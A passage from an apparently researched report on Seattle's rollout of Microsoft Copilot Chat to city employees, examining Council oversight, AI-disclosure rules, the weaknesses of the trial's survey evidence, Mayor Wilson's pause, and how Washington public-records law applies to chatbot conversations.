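The Council had less control. It relied mainly on a request for quarterly AI reports, which it attached to the 2026 budget as a "statement of legislative intent". Five members sponsored the request: Alexis Mercedes Rinck, Rob Saka, Mark Solomon, Robert Kettle and Sara Nelson. According to the City of Seattle's *2026 Adopted Budget*, they wanted the reports to cover the pilots and their costs, AI features in existing software, and plans for larger rollouts and partnerships. In the statement, the Council noted that most AI projects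 so far had cost little or nothing, which left the city with "almost no ongoing AI liabilities".

The reports gave the Council information but no veto. The first was due on 1 April 2026, which was poor timing for influencing Copilot Chat, because under Harrell's schedule every employee would have had the chatbot about a month earlier.

The Council has more control over surveillance technology. According to the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026), a Council ordinance sets review and approval requirements for these tools and requires the chief technology officer to report on all technology purchases within 30 days of the end of each quarter. An ordinance is also harder to undo than a departmental policy. The advisory team's 2023 proposal for a joint resolution would have given the AI principles the backing of both branches. The chief technology officer can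 update a departmental policy more quickly when products change, but a new mayor and a new technology officer can also rewrite it without asking the Council.

### Weak points in the disclosure rules

Seattle's attribution rule requires employees to credit an AI system when its text makes up a "substantive" part of the final product, but the city has not defined "substantive" with a percentage or any other test. If a parks employee asks Copilot Chat for a first draft of a notice about a pool closure and then rewrites half of it, managers might disagree about whether the notice needs a disclosure line.

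The threshold for disclosing AI use was deliberately vague, at least at first. The advisory team proposed letting departments set it until the field matured, but also wanted each department to write its threshold down. The 2023 policy left the decision to departments without that requirement. Practices can therefore vary widely across the 39 departments, and a resident who sees no disclosure cannot conclude that a person wrote the text. Loter's original memo had been simpler and stricter, telling employees to label any AI-generated content they used in an official capacity.

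A required disclosure should name the AI system and the department that checked the text. The city's sample disclosure names "ChatGPT 4.0". Seattle IT later cancelled a trial of the same product family.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Rob Lloyd, then the chief technology officer, told Sanford in September 2025 that there "aren't any penalties per se" for employees who break the disclosure rules. The 2023 policy had allowed department leaders to respond to violations with discipline, loss of access or, at worst, dismissal. Both can be true if managers have a general power to discipline staff but no set penalty for omitting a disclosure. Some flexibility is sensible for minor omissions, such as a missing footnote on a pool notice. But violations are also hard to detect, because edited AI text often looks like other office writing. With an unclear threshold and no set penalty, the rule relies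 mostly on employees' willingness to follow it.

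## What the 500-employee trial measured

Seattle IT's case for giving Copilot Chat to every employee rested mostly on a survey. About 500 people used the chatbot from September to November 2025, and the 185 who answered the survey estimated that it saved them an average of 2.5 hours a week. The department published no measurements of the work itself, such as how long a typical letter took with and without the tool, or how many errors the drafts contained. The survey is decent evidence that many testers found Copilot Chat useful, but much weaker evidence of how much time the city would save by giving it to everyone.

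### How the trial ran

Seattle IT ran the trial in two waves. Introductory training in August covered how to write prompts and handle data. Two sessions in October, each for a particular group of testers, covered practical uses and the city's rules on responsible AI. Lunchtime sessions in November taught advanced prompting and let staff question the vendor's specialists.

Employees used the chatbot in their ordinary jobs and reported how it went. Seattle IT didn't describe a comparison group of employees without the chatbot or explain how it chose the 500. The selection matters because volunteers who are curious about AI may get more out of a chatbot than employees picked at random.

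The city was still working out how to judge AI trials while this one was under way. According to the transcript of the Seattle Community Technology Advisory Board's *November 18, 2025 Meeting* (2025), Ginger Armbruster, the city's chief privacy officer, told the volunteer board that staff were meeting regularly about Copilot and collecting as much qualitative evidence as they could. A board member asked what "kill criteria" would end a trial early if problems with privacy, bias or security emerged. Armbruster said she hoped reviews, user surveys and checks on a tool's output would reveal such problems, but she gave no error rate or other limit at which the city would stop a trial.

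### What the testers reported

Seattle IT reported to the City Council in April 2026 that 83% of testers found business value in Copilot Chat and 79% had a positive experience with it. Staff found the tool easy to use but encountered "occasional inaccuracies" and gaps in its integration with other software. The department did not publish how often the errors occurred or how serious they were.

*Value Report 2025*, Seattle IT's annual review, gives the number of survey responses (185), but the April report does not. A council member who read only the April report would have seen 500 users and 83% approval, and could easily have assumed that about 415 people approved. If the 83% refers to the 185 respondents, about 154 people approved.

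Wilson later drew on the same results in the May letter, published by the Seattle Office of the Mayor, writing that hundreds of employees had taken part in early testing and "overwhelmingly reported positive results". Hundreds did take part, but the published survey includes positive reports from only about 150 of them.

The testers thought Copilot Chat helped most with drafting and editing documents, summarising meeting notes and doing research. They also mentioned clearer writing and quick access to policies and regulations, according to GeekWire. Seattle IT did not publish hours saved for each task, so this list reflects the benefits testers noticed and can't be used to rank them.

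Looking up policies is the riskiest item on the list. If an employee pastes in the text of a rule, the chatbot can help her find the relevant paragraph. If she asks about the rule without pasting it in, the answer saves time only if it is right, and she may have to find the rule anyway to check.

The rest of the list looks typical of office chatbots. Yilmaz, Suri and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's work chatbot and found that writing was the main use, though information retrieval and analysis were also common. In a survey of American employees from the second quarter of 2026, AI users most often turned to it for writing, research and problem-solving, but those who used it for coding and automation reported the largest productivity gains (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Few of Seattle's patrol officers or repair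 crews do much coding or automation.

### The arithmetic behind 2.5 hours

The 185 survey responses represent 37% of the 500 users. GeekWire also reported that testers collectively saved "more than 450 hours" a week. That figure almost certainly covers only the people who answered the survey, because 185 people saving 2.5 hours each would save 462.5 hours a week, while all 500 would save 1,250.

The savings of the other 315 testers are unknown. If they saved no time, the average across the whole trial would be 462.5 ÷ 500, or about 0.9 hours a week. That assumption is deliberately harsh, since plenty of people ignore surveys about tools they like. If the respondents' own estimates are about right, the average for all 500 is probably between 0.9 and 2.5 hours a week.

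The same calculation gives a much wider range for business value. The share for the whole trial would be 31% if none of the 315 testers who did not respond found any, and 94% if all of them did. For the share to reach 80%, about 246 of the 315, or 78%, would have to have found value in the tool. That is possible, but nothing in the published results shows that they did.

An average can also hide big differences between users. Some testers reported saving more than eight hours a week, but Seattle IT did not publish how many. If 20 people each saved eight hours, they would account for 160 of the 462.5 hours, and the remaining 165 respondents would average about 1.8 hours. A median, the middle respondent's figure, would be less sensitive to a few enthusiasts or people who misread the question. The same caution applies to San Francisco's generative AI trial, in which more than 2,000 testers reported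 gains of "up to" five hours a week, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Brings AI Technology to San Francisco Government*.

### Who answers a survey about a chatbot

Employees who were keen on Copilot may have been more likely to join the trial, which would make the 500 testers a poor guide to the other 13,000 or so employees. Keen testers may also have been more likely to answer the survey, in which case the 185 who answered would not represent even the 500.

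A much larger British trial offers some evidence on the second problem. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports both survey answers and usage data from Microsoft's dashboard. About 20% of licence holders had not used the tool in the previous 30 days, according to the dashboard, but only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it at all. The two measures differ, since someone could have tried the tool once in October and never returned to it. But the size of the gap suggests that people who had lost interest in the tool, or never opened it, were less likely to answer the survey.

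There is also evidence that self-selection matters less than one might fear. When the UK's Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, it gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no significant difference in satisfaction between the volunteers and the randomly chosen staff who answered the department's survey. The two groups responded at significantly different rates, though, and randomly chosen staff who disliked the tool may not have answered, so the finding is reassuring but not conclusive.

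Seattle could easily have checked for some of this. It controlled the licences and could have compared how often respondents and non-respondents opened the chatbot. In its April report, the city described participation as "active and robust" but gave no usage figures. It could also have asked employees waiting for the second wave the same workload questions as those already using the tool in the first, which would have given it a small comparison group.

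### Why time saved is not the same as work produced

A tester asked how much time Copilot Chat saved her on a briefing knows roughly how long she spent on it, but she has to guess how long it would have taken without the tool. People who enjoy using the tool may overestimate the savings, and people who hope to keep it have a reason to.

Even an accurate estimate of the time saved on one task can mislead if it leaves out time the tool adds elsewhere. The Department for Business and Trade tried to account for this by asking licence holders to keep a diary for a week. They recorded each task they did with the tool, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The difference was the initial saving. The department then counted that saving as a loss if the person didn't use the output or did the task only because they had the tool.

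Suppose an employee uses Copilot to draft a briefing in 40 minutes instead of the usual hour, saving 20 minutes. She spends another 40 minutes on a second briefing, but the draft is so poor that she throws it away. She then spends 15 minutes generating a picture for a presentation that would otherwise have had none. If the time spent on the discarded draft and the picture counts as lost, she has lost 35 minutes overall, but she might well remember the first briefing when a survey asks about time saved.

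The method somewhat undervalues extra work because it treats everything new as worthless. If Copilot Chat lets a parks employee write a plain-language notice that nobody would otherwise have had time to write, the time spent on it has produced something useful. Seattle IT reported no adjustment of either kind, so its 2.5 hours may include time saved on drafts that testers later discarded and may leave out useful work they would not otherwise have done.

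A city employee who finishes a report 30 minutes early with Copilot might answer more residents' emails, check the report more carefully or go home on time. All of these can be good outcomes, but only the first would show up as more work done. The 462.5 hours in Seattle's survey equal the working week of about 12 full-time employees, but the city didn't necessarily gain the output of 12 more people, because the hours were spread in small amounts across 185 jobs.

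### The city's own test

The AI Plan included a test, which Seattle calls proof of value, for deciding whether a trialled tool had proved its worth. The city intended it to guard against "vendor hype and anecdote". The test includes thresholds for user opinion, a comparison with the old way of working and an audit of the tool's errors. The table compares each requirement with what Seattle IT published for Copilot Chat in the Value Report and the April report.

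| Requirement | Published result for Copilot Chat |
|---|---|
| Specific, measurable objectives | General aims of higher productivity and smoother communication; no numerical target |
| At least 80% of trial users report business value | 83% |
| At least 80% positive rating for user experience | 79% |
| Full alignment with business goals and city values | Seattle IT judged the tool aligned with its responsible AI principles |
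| All trial users educated in the city's responsible AI principles | No completion rate |
| Benchmark and measured benefits against the previous approach | None |
| Accuracy within acceptable limits, including bias and hallucination audits | No audit results; "occasional inaccuracies" noted |
| A "yes" on whether the city can support the tool and extend it | Ready for citywide use |

Copilot Chat passed the 80% threshold for business value, with 83%, and narrowly missed it for user experience, with 79%. If the 185 respondents are the base, 79% is about 146 people and 80% is 148, and a gap of two people is too small to justify rejecting a useful tool. The 83% isn't a clear pass either, because the margin of error would be four or five points in either direction even if the respondents were a random sample of the 500 employees. Both results are too close to 80% to show which side of the threshold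 the full group was on.

The missing audit is more serious than the missing point. Users can't report errors they didn't notice, so a tester who accepts a plausible but false date will report a positive experience and a time saving. An audit could catch such errors by having someone compare a sample of summaries with their source documents and count the mistakes. To check for bias, staff could give the chatbot requests that differ only in a detail such as a resident's name and compare the replies. Seattle IT may have done some of this internally, since Armbruster had mentioned checks on outputs, but it published no results.

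It is also hard to confirm that every tester met the training requirement. Seattle IT's live AI sessions had 308 participants in total, too few to include all 500 people in the trial. The rest may have viewed the department's training videos and presentations, which had 699 views, but view counts do not show who watched.

The city had harder evidence from its trial of CivCheck, the permit-screening software, because that trial measured changes in the work itself. Seattle IT reported that the average time for intake review fell by about half and correction cycles per review fell by 35%. In the same trial, 86% of users in the construction department reported business value, only slightly more than for Copilot Chat. Yet in April CivCheck was still awaiting a decision, while Seattle IT listed Copilot Chat for citywide deployment.

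It made sense to treat the two tools differently because CivCheck was competing with other permit-screening tools and needed a budget, while Copilot Chat added no licence cost. A permit program also has something obvious to count, unlike a chatbot used for tasks as varied as emails and spreadsheets. Seattle IT defined "ready for larger enterprise rollout" as having completed the trial, proof of value, communication and engagement process. The definition did not require a tool to meet every threshold in that process.

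The argument for releasing Copilot Chat therefore didn't depend on the 2.5-hour figure being accurate. Even saving 20 minutes a week might justify a tool that costs the city only training and support. A serious error in something the city sends to a resident could outweigh a small time saving, but the published evaluation gave the Council little basis for judging how likely such an error was.

### Larger trials in the British government

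Better evidence on office chatbots comes from three British evaluations of the paid product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Government Digital Service ran a trial across 12 public bodies. Two of them, the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), also published their own evaluations. DWP (2026) is the strongest of the three because it surveyed a large group of employees who did not have the tool.

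| | Seattle IT | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to November 2025 | October to December 2024 | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Users | About 500 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Responses | 185 (37%) | 7,115 (36%) | 32% | 1,716 users (48%) |
| Comparison group | None reported | None | 11 non-users, in interviews and observed tasks | 2,535 non-users |
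| Average time saved | 2.5 hours a week | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks, losses on some | 19 minutes a day |

The British average of 26 minutes a day comes to 2 hours and 10 minutes over a five-day week, not far below Seattle's figure, but both estimates rely on users' own reports. The Government Digital Service asked people to choose a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. It then used the middle of each range, except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes. Under that method, a Seattle tester who reported saving eight hours a week, or 96 minutes a day, would have counted for five hours. The cap makes the British average less sensitive to extreme answers. The service also found that 17% of users noticed no clear saving. Seattle did not publish an equivalent figure for its trial.

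DWP asked users and non-users about their work, then used regression to estimate how far the two groups differed after allowing for job, grade, demographic characteristics and enthusiasm for AI. The estimated saving averaged 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, with the largest savings in searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes). On a seven-point scale, users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than comparable non-users did, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

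If the 19 minutes is a daily total, it comes to about 95 minutes a week, roughly a third less than Seattle's testers reported. The two trials also differed in product, jobs and questions, so the gap can't be taken as the amount people exaggerate when there is no comparison group. DWP acknowledged that it gave out licences first come, first served, often through managers or colleagues, that it collected no data before the trial, and that all its outcomes were self-reported. Its adjustment for enthusiasm is only as good as the survey's measure of enthusiasm, so some of the 19 minutes may still reflect the kind of person who asks for a licence. A randomised trial would address this by letting chance decide who gets the tool.

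In the Department for Business and Trade's trial, satisfaction was high, at 72%, and people saved time on most written tasks. But the department found no evidence that those savings had raised productivity, and the testers' colleagues had not noticed any improvement in the testers' work. The trial could have missed a gain in productivity, because it lasted only three months, only six non-users were interviewed, and small gains spread over many tasks would be hard for a colleague to spot.

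Some of the reported time losses come from very few recorded tasks. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that scheduling took about 35 minutes longer with Copilot and generating images added about 30 minutes. Scheduling accounted for only 14 of the more than 1,400 tasks recorded in the department's diaries, and image generation for 22. The most frequent use, with 234 entries, was transcribing or summarising meetings. The losses on scheduling and images are a reason not to use Copilot for everything, but they are weak evidence of how it affects an employee who mostly uses it to draft letters.

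The findings of the three British studies only partly apply to Seattle, because the paid product can draw on far more of an employee's work material than Copilot Chat can. DWP's largest saving came from searching for information, where Copilot Chat has access to less material. The savings on drafting and editing are more relevant, since an employee can paste a draft into either product. DWP also limited its trial to head-office staff, excluding those in job centres. Multiplying 2.5 hours by Seattle's whole workforce would overstate the savings, since Seattle IT expected the main benefits to go to "knowledge workers".

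### Newer models since the trial

AI models have improved greatly since the autumn of 2025, and the British trials used models from about a year before that. The best current models make fewer mistakes on routine office work and can handle longer and more complicated requests, so the testers' complaints about inaccuracy may be out of date. The employees who received Copilot Chat in May 2026 may not have received all of these improvements, because new models tend to reach Microsoft's government version late.

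Better models could save employees more time, but they also make an accuracy audit more important. People learn to check a chatbot's summaries when one in five is wrong, but they may stop when only one in 200 is, making the city's human reviewer less likely to catch an error that matters. Seattle would need to repeat the test with the current version to find out which effect is larger. It would also need to test the chatbot as employees now use it, since Microsoft's April 2026 change appears to have removed the side panel in Word and Excel that was available when the 185 respondents answered.

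## The pause: what stopped, what continued and why

Wilson paused the rollout in February 2026, around the time every employee was due to get Copilot Chat. Officials explained the pause in broad terms, saying the new administration wanted the city's AI work to match its priorities. The administration also reportedly had questions about privacy, public disclosure and jobs. No published account attributes the pause to a fault in the chatbot. The record fits a new mayor wanting to review a big decision she had inherited before carrying it out.

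### When it happened

Harrell approved the launch before he left office, according to GeekWire. The exact date of Wilson's decision to stop it is not public. GeekWire reported that the pause happened "last month" and used the same words for the resignation of chief technology officer Rob Lloyd, who told staff on 26 February that he was leaving. That puts the pause in February too. Sanford (2026), in *Seattle city employees now allowed to use Microsoft’s AI Copilot chatbot*, wrote only that Wilson acted shortly after taking office.

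The public seems to have learned of the pause from the press. GeekWire credits The Seattle Times with the first report, on a Monday. KNKX's story came out on Thursday 19 March, so if GeekWire is right that the Times was first, the Monday was 2, 9 or 16 March. By then the planned rollout date had passed.

### What stopped and what went on

The pause kept Copilot Chat from the more than 13,000 people outside the trial, but it didn't take away any tool they had been using. The 500 testers kept their access.

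Seattle IT kept preparing for a wider release during the pause. Its spokesperson, Megan Erb, told KNKX that it was still holding "educational roadshows" for departments and working on data governance, which means deciding who may use which city data and keeping that data in good order. In January, Seattle IT had started to outline a course for managers on privacy, public records and overseeing work that staff produce with AI. An introductory curriculum for all employees ran from October through March.

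Other AI projects also continued. Seattle IT reported on 1 April that six departments were running AI pilots and that the construction department was about to start testing a chatbot that sorts customers' enquiries. In January, Wilson's first month, Seattle IT completed an agreement with the University of Washington for joint AI work and set aside up to $50,000 for it. Readers could take a headline such as Washington Retail's *Seattle pauses citywide AI rollout for workers* to mean a broader halt than the one Wilson ordered.

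It is less clear whether the pause covered Copilot Studio, the tool for building agents. Erb told KNKX that the administration had paused "Copilot efforts", which could mean more than the chatbot. In April, Seattle Public Utilities was still waiting for Copilot Studio's release before it could launch its human resources chatbot, but Seattle IT did not attribute the wait to the mayor.

The April report still listed Copilot Chat as approved for citywide use and did not mention that Wilson had held it back. It did record the halts to ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a reason for each. The report's focus on the previous administration may explain the omission. But the Council had asked for these reports partly to follow larger AI rollouts, and this one left out the most important news about the largest rollout.

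### The reasons officials gave

Erb gave the most direct explanation to KNKX, saying the Wilson administration had paused the work to make sure that "the AI direction reflected their priorities". She told KNKX and GeekWire that the delay was part of a "phased approach" meant to ensure that the city tested its tools responsibly, met privacy and security requirements and chose tools with clear benefits.

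The "phased approach" is a weaker explanation for the pause than it seems, because Copilot Chat had already been through the city's privacy and security review and a two-wave trial. The rollout was the obvious next phase. Erb may have meant that the new administration wanted another round of checks, but she did not describe one or name a condition that Copilot Chat still had to meet.

The mayor's office gave more specific reasons, according to the newsletter of Washington Retail, a trade association. The office reportedly wanted time to evaluate data privacy, public disclosure requirements and the possible effect on the workforce, and had set no timeline for resuming. The newsletter quotes no official, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the mayor. But the reasons it lists fit what Wilson said when she ended the pause. She thanked Seattle IT for its work on privacy and disclosure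 and gave staff assurances about their jobs.

In May, Sanford reported that Wilson had wanted more time to check whether the chatbot fit the city's values. This reason is similar to Erb's remark about priorities and about as general.

### How well the explanations fit

A technical fault is the least likely explanation for the pause. If Copilot Chat had been leaking data or losing records, leaving 500 people using it would have made little sense. Seattle IT was also willing to stop AI tools for technical reasons and to put those reasons in writing. On 10 February, the same month as Wilson's pause, city leaders halted the ChatGPT trial indefinitely because the product did not meet required data-handling standards.

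Concerns about privacy and disclosure are more plausible, because they grow with the number of users. Each conversation can leave a record that the city may have to keep, find and release. Procedures that work for 500 people's chats may not work for those of 13,000, even if the software works as designed. The ChatGPT decision may have alerted the new administration to the problem, although no source connects the two.

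Worries about jobs would also have been reasonable that month. Seattle faced a deficit of about $140 million for the following year, and The Seattle Times reported that Wilson was asking departments to plan for cuts of 5% to 10%, according to GeekWire's *City of Seattle CTO Rob Lloyd is resigning*. If a department announced a chatbot that saves each user 2.5 hours a week while it was planning cuts, employees could easily take the chatbot as preparation for layoffs. That might make a mayor hesitate, but this is an inference, and no official gave the budget as a reason. Saving money doesn't explain the pause, since Copilot Chat carried no added licence fee.

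The remaining explanation is the one Erb gave, that a new administration was reviewing what it had inherited. It has the best support, because a named official stated it and it is consistent with everything else on the record. But it fits partly because it is so broad. A new mayor could give the same reason for delaying almost any project, and it doesn't show which of her priorities Copilot Chat might have conflicted with.

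### Rob Lloyd's departure

Lloyd resigned close to the time of the pause, and the two events may be connected. He had presented the AI Plan alongside Harrell, and PubliCola's *Former City Department Director Admonished by PDC; City IT Director Resigns* (2026) described him as a "gung-ho AI proponent". The mayor's spokesperson confirmed the resignation but did not answer when PubliCola asked whether Wilson had wanted him out. Her message to IT staff thanked him in a few polite sentences.

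Lloyd gave a friendlier account. He told GeekWire that Wilson had invited him to stay and that he was excited about his new job as executive director of the Center for Digital Government, where he would work with state and local governments across the country. He mentioned in his resignation letter that the mayor was reshaping her executive team and planning for the budget and the summer's World Cup matches.

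He expanded on this in an interview, *Seattle CTO Rob Lloyd to step down for new role* (Andrews, 2026). He said that half of the city's cabinet was new and that it was "appropriate to make space for different approaches". He could have been referring to a disagreement over AI or to the ordinary turnover that follows an election. The published interview covers payroll software, a criminal case system and public safety technology, and does not mention Copilot.

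Both events happened in February, and it isn't clear whether Wilson paused the rollout before or after Lloyd decided to leave. Later events suggest that the city wasn't simply waiting for a new technology chief. Lloyd's last day was 27 March, and Wilson had named Tracye Cantrell, the assistant chief technology officer, as interim head. When Shannon Smith took over on 8 June, every employee had already had access to Copilot Chat for a month. Smith came from the company CAI, where, according to the City of Seattle, the work had included AI and cybersecurity projects for city and county agencies.

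### The police cameras

On 19 March, the day KNKX published its story about Copilot, Wilson announced a pause on another technology project from the Harrell years. The police department had been piloting 62 street cameras in three areas since April 2025, and staff at a "Real Time Crime Center" could use them when a relevant 911 call came in. Late in 2025, before anyone had completed an evaluation, Harrell and the Council agreed to add three more neighbourhoods.

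Wilson stopped the expansion until an audit of privacy and data governance was complete and the city had strengthened its policies. Her remarks, published as Seattle Mayor's Office's *Mayor Wilson announces next steps on surveillance pilot project* (2026), set out several exceptions:

- The city would install cameras in the Stadium District for the World Cup but keep them off unless it learned of a credible threat.
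- It would switch off one existing camera with a view of a clinic that provides reproductive and gender-affirming care.
- Police would stop using automatic licence plate readers until the city was sure that its practices complied with a new state law.

She also promised to turn off every camera if federal immigration enforcement surged in Seattle as it had in Minneapolis.

| | Copilot Chat | Police cameras |
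|---|---|---|
| Left running | Access for about 500 testers | Existing cameras, apart from one |
| Put on hold | Access for all other employees | Expansion to three neighbourhoods |
| Evaluation at the time | Finished, and based largely on a survey | Unfinished |
| Published condition for resuming | None | Completed audit and stronger policies |
| Public explanation | Statements from a spokesperson | Remarks by the mayor, questions from reporters and a town hall |

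In both cases Wilson left a trial in place and stopped it from growing. She said of the cameras that enlarging a pilot before the city has fully evaluated its effects is "not good governance". She also objected that too many of the cameras' protections were operating procedures rather than enforceable policy. A similar objection would apply to Copilot Chat, whose main safeguard is employees remembering to check its output. But Wilson did not mention Copilot in those remarks, and Seattle IT considered the chatbot's evaluation complete.

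The cameras were also a much more public issue. Wilson had criticised the expansion during her campaign, whereas AI in city offices hardly came up. Footage of people near a clinic, or of immigrants on their way to work, could do serious harm if federal authorities obtained it. Two council members, Bob Kettle and Maritza Rivera, supported the audit but wanted it done quickly because of the World Cup, according to The Seattle Medium's *Wilson Pauses CCTV Expansion, Orders Audit As Councilmembers Urge Quick Review* (2026). The camera decision is therefore decent evidence of how Wilson handles trials she inherits, but weaker evidence of what she thought about Copilot.

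### What the unions said

There is no public evidence that the unions asked for the pause, though they had an interest in the rollout. KNKX, GeekWire and Washington Retail quoted no union in their reports on the pause.

PROTEC17's most detailed public comment came in September 2025, when its executive director, Karen Estevenin, expressed to Sundberg both worry about job cuts and interest in "smart, safe, and effective uses" of AI. That isn't enough evidence to call the union an opponent of Copilot.

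When the City of Seattle announced its AI Plan, it committed to working with the unions to "protect jobs, and preserve the rights of workers". Harrell acknowledged that some tasks "could possibly be replaced by AI" and said the city would discuss these openly with the unions.

Seattle IT later cited its outreach on Copilot Chat as an example of that cooperation. According to its April report, it told two groups about the rollout plan and the training: PROTEC17 together with a coalition of city unions, and IBEW 77, an electrical workers' union. Topics included using AI to relieve burdens that employees had identified.

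This is the employer's account, and it omits dates and the unions' replies. Informing a union of a plan is also different from letting the union change it. In the same report, Seattle IT warned that testing AI without the input of represented employees "risks undermining both effectiveness and the trust" that innovation needs. The city had started badly by that standard, since PROTEC17 was still trying to work out what the AI Plan meant for its members in the month the Copilot trial began.

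Two bills in Washington's 2025-26 legislative session, HB 1622 and SB 5422, could have given the unions more say by allowing bargaining over matters related to the use of AI. Neither advanced, though legislators did pass bills that session on companion chatbots and on telling users when AI has created or altered content. The unions could still bargain over pay and working conditions, as usual, but they gained no new right to negotiate over AI. That left city employees more dependent on the mayor's goodwill, because a promise to protect jobs is easier to drop if it is in a press release than if it is in a contract.

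### The case for waiting

The fullest arguments for caution came from Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist, who made them to Sundberg about five months before the pause. The record does not show that Wilson relied on them, but they give reasons to hesitate that a satisfaction survey would not capture.

One concern is that people may lose skills they stop practising. Bender said the city "really ought to be evaluating impacts on deskilling". Sundberg pointed to a study of doctors who regularly used AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. Within six months, the rate at which they found a certain type of polyp without AI fell from 28% to 22%. She also cited research from MIT's Media Lab in which people who wrote essays with a language model were less mentally engaged than people who used a search engine or no tool.

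Neither study followed city employees, and drafting a letter about water bills is very different from reading a colonoscopy. The concern still matters in Seattle because the city relies on a human in the loop. An employee who no longer writes such letters herself may get worse at noticing when a draft omits an exemption or misstates a deadline. Human review could then become less effective even if everyone kept following the rule. Seattle IT did not report testing for this.

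A wider release also makes Bender's warning that the reviewing employee can end up with the blame more serious. Sundberg called a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the worker absorbs the impact of a system's failure as the front of a car does in a crash. A full rollout would have made thousands of employees answerable for AI text when few of them had attended the city's live AI training.

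A dispute at the police department showed that the existing rules were already hard to apply. An anonymous complaint alleged that the department had used AI to write blog posts and a statement from the police chief. A detection tool rated the texts as probably written wholly or partly by AI, though such tools can be wrong. The department denied using generative AI "in a substantive way", the threshold at which the city's policy requires disclosure. The Office of Police Accountability passed the complaint to a supervisor, so it could lead to training or coaching at most. Giving every department a drafting tool before clarifying that threshold would lead to more disputes like this.

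These points support a delay only if the city uses the time to address them, for example by measuring errors or defining "substantive". A short delay would not satisfy Bender, because she sees no appropriate use for machine-written text. Her more practical advice was for the city to be specific about what it wants to automate, choose well-tested uses and make clear who is accountable. She also worried about whom poor automation would harm, because wealthy residents can often avoid bad city services while everyone else is stuck with them.

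Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls*, later criticized a different Seattle system, software that listens to emergency calls without callers' knowledge and suggests to dispatchers how to triage them. The article isn't evidence about Copilot, but it does point to something odd about the pause, which held back an office chatbot while the city's 911 call software stayed in use. A bad suggestion during a medical emergency could do far more harm than a bad meeting summary. New tools are easier to stop than established ones, so a review triggered by a rollout date won't necessarily start with the riskiest system.

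### The case against waiting

Seattle already had the licence, the security approval and a favourable trial, so the pause withheld a tool that some employees would have found useful. It lasted between nine and ten weeks, from late February to 4 May. Testers reported saving an average of 2.5 hours a week. At that rate, an office worker who used Copilot Chat as they did would have saved about 24 hours over the pause. On the more sceptical assumption that testers who didn't respond to the survey saved nothing, the figure is about nine hours. Both figures are too high for someone who would have needed weeks to learn the tool, and for a line worker who would rarely have opened it.

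More seriously, the pause may lead employees who want a chatbot to use one the city hasn't approved. KNKX obtained chat logs, all from before Wilson took office, in which city staff used ChatGPT for emails, presentations and grant applications without the city's authorisation. Copilot Chat would at least have kept such work under the city's contract with Microsoft and in a system city administrators could search.

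Everett, a smaller city north of Seattle, made that choice in 2025. It had paid for ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees while others used the free version, then told staff to use Microsoft Copilot for security and compatibility, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Its mayor, Cassie Franklin, said it would be "silly not to" learn to use AI. Everett's experience shows that another city found the argument convincing, but the argument depends on how many employees gave up ChatGPT once they had Copilot, which Everett's experience doesn't show.

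Wilson made much the same case when she ended the pause, relying on two points that were just as true in February. In the letter that the City of Seattle published on 4 May, she wrote that "burying our heads in the sand" would not stop people from using these tools or help the city meet its privacy and records duties.

She could also have chosen a partial release. The city could have opened Copilot Chat one department at a time, starting with those whose managers had been trained, or offered it first to employees who completed a short course on records and accuracy. Either option would have given some staff an approved alternative to ChatGPT during the review. Neither Seattle IT nor the mayor's office publicly explained why the city did not choose a partial release.

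## Public records, ChatGPT and unapproved AI tools

In Washington, a city employee's conversation with a chatbot about city business is a public record, even if it takes place at home on a private account. The city has to keep the record for as long as state law requires and find it when someone requests it. This is fairly easy with Copilot Chat but hard with a personal ChatGPT account. Some Seattle employees were using ChatGPT without permission well before the pause.

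### Why a chat is a public record

Two chapters of the Revised Code of Washington (RCW) apply. RCW 40.14 governs how long agencies keep records and when they may destroy them. RCW 42.56, the Public Records Act, requires agencies to make records available to the public, with narrow exemptions. Under both laws, the Seattle Public Library's *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2025 policy, requires staff to preserve or destroy their AI records on schedule and to search for them when a request arrives.

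The retention law covers any document an agency makes or receives in connection with public business, "regardless of physical form or characteristics". Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (June 2024) applies that definition to chatbots and concludes that both prompts and replies are public records if they relate to public business, whether the account belongs to the agency or the employee.

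Chats probably also meet the Public Records Act's own definitions. MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments, treats saved prompts and replies much like search histories in its guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments* and considers them "likely" public records. The law firm Schwabe is similarly cautious in *Navigating the Digital Tide*. If a port employee drafts a press release with a chatbot, the text could be a public record once the port uses it, and so could the prompts behind it.

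In an unpublished 2015 decision, a Washington appeals court rejected the argument that breaking the retention law in itself violates the Public Records Act, according to *Records Management Statutes and Principles Applicable to State Agencies*. A city that deletes a chat too early may therefore have broken only the retention law.

### How long the city has to keep it

Chats have no single retention period. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) tells agencies to consider each chat's subject and purpose. If an employee uses a chatbot as a sounding board for ideas, the chat can count as transitory, and the agency can destroy it when it's no longer needed. If the employee uses the chatbot to develop an ordinance or a strategic plan, the chat falls under the retention rules for that work. Some records also have archival value, according to King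 County's guidance, and agencies can't simply destroy those when the retention period ends.

In July 2024 MRSC argued that agencies probably don't have to retain prompts on their own, because a log of prompts resembles a web browser's history, which the state's retention schedule treats as transitory. The comparison fits a prompt like "parking rules in Tacoma", but it fits less well if an employee pastes in a draft ordinance and asks the chatbot to rewrite the section on penalties, because the prompt then contains part of the work.

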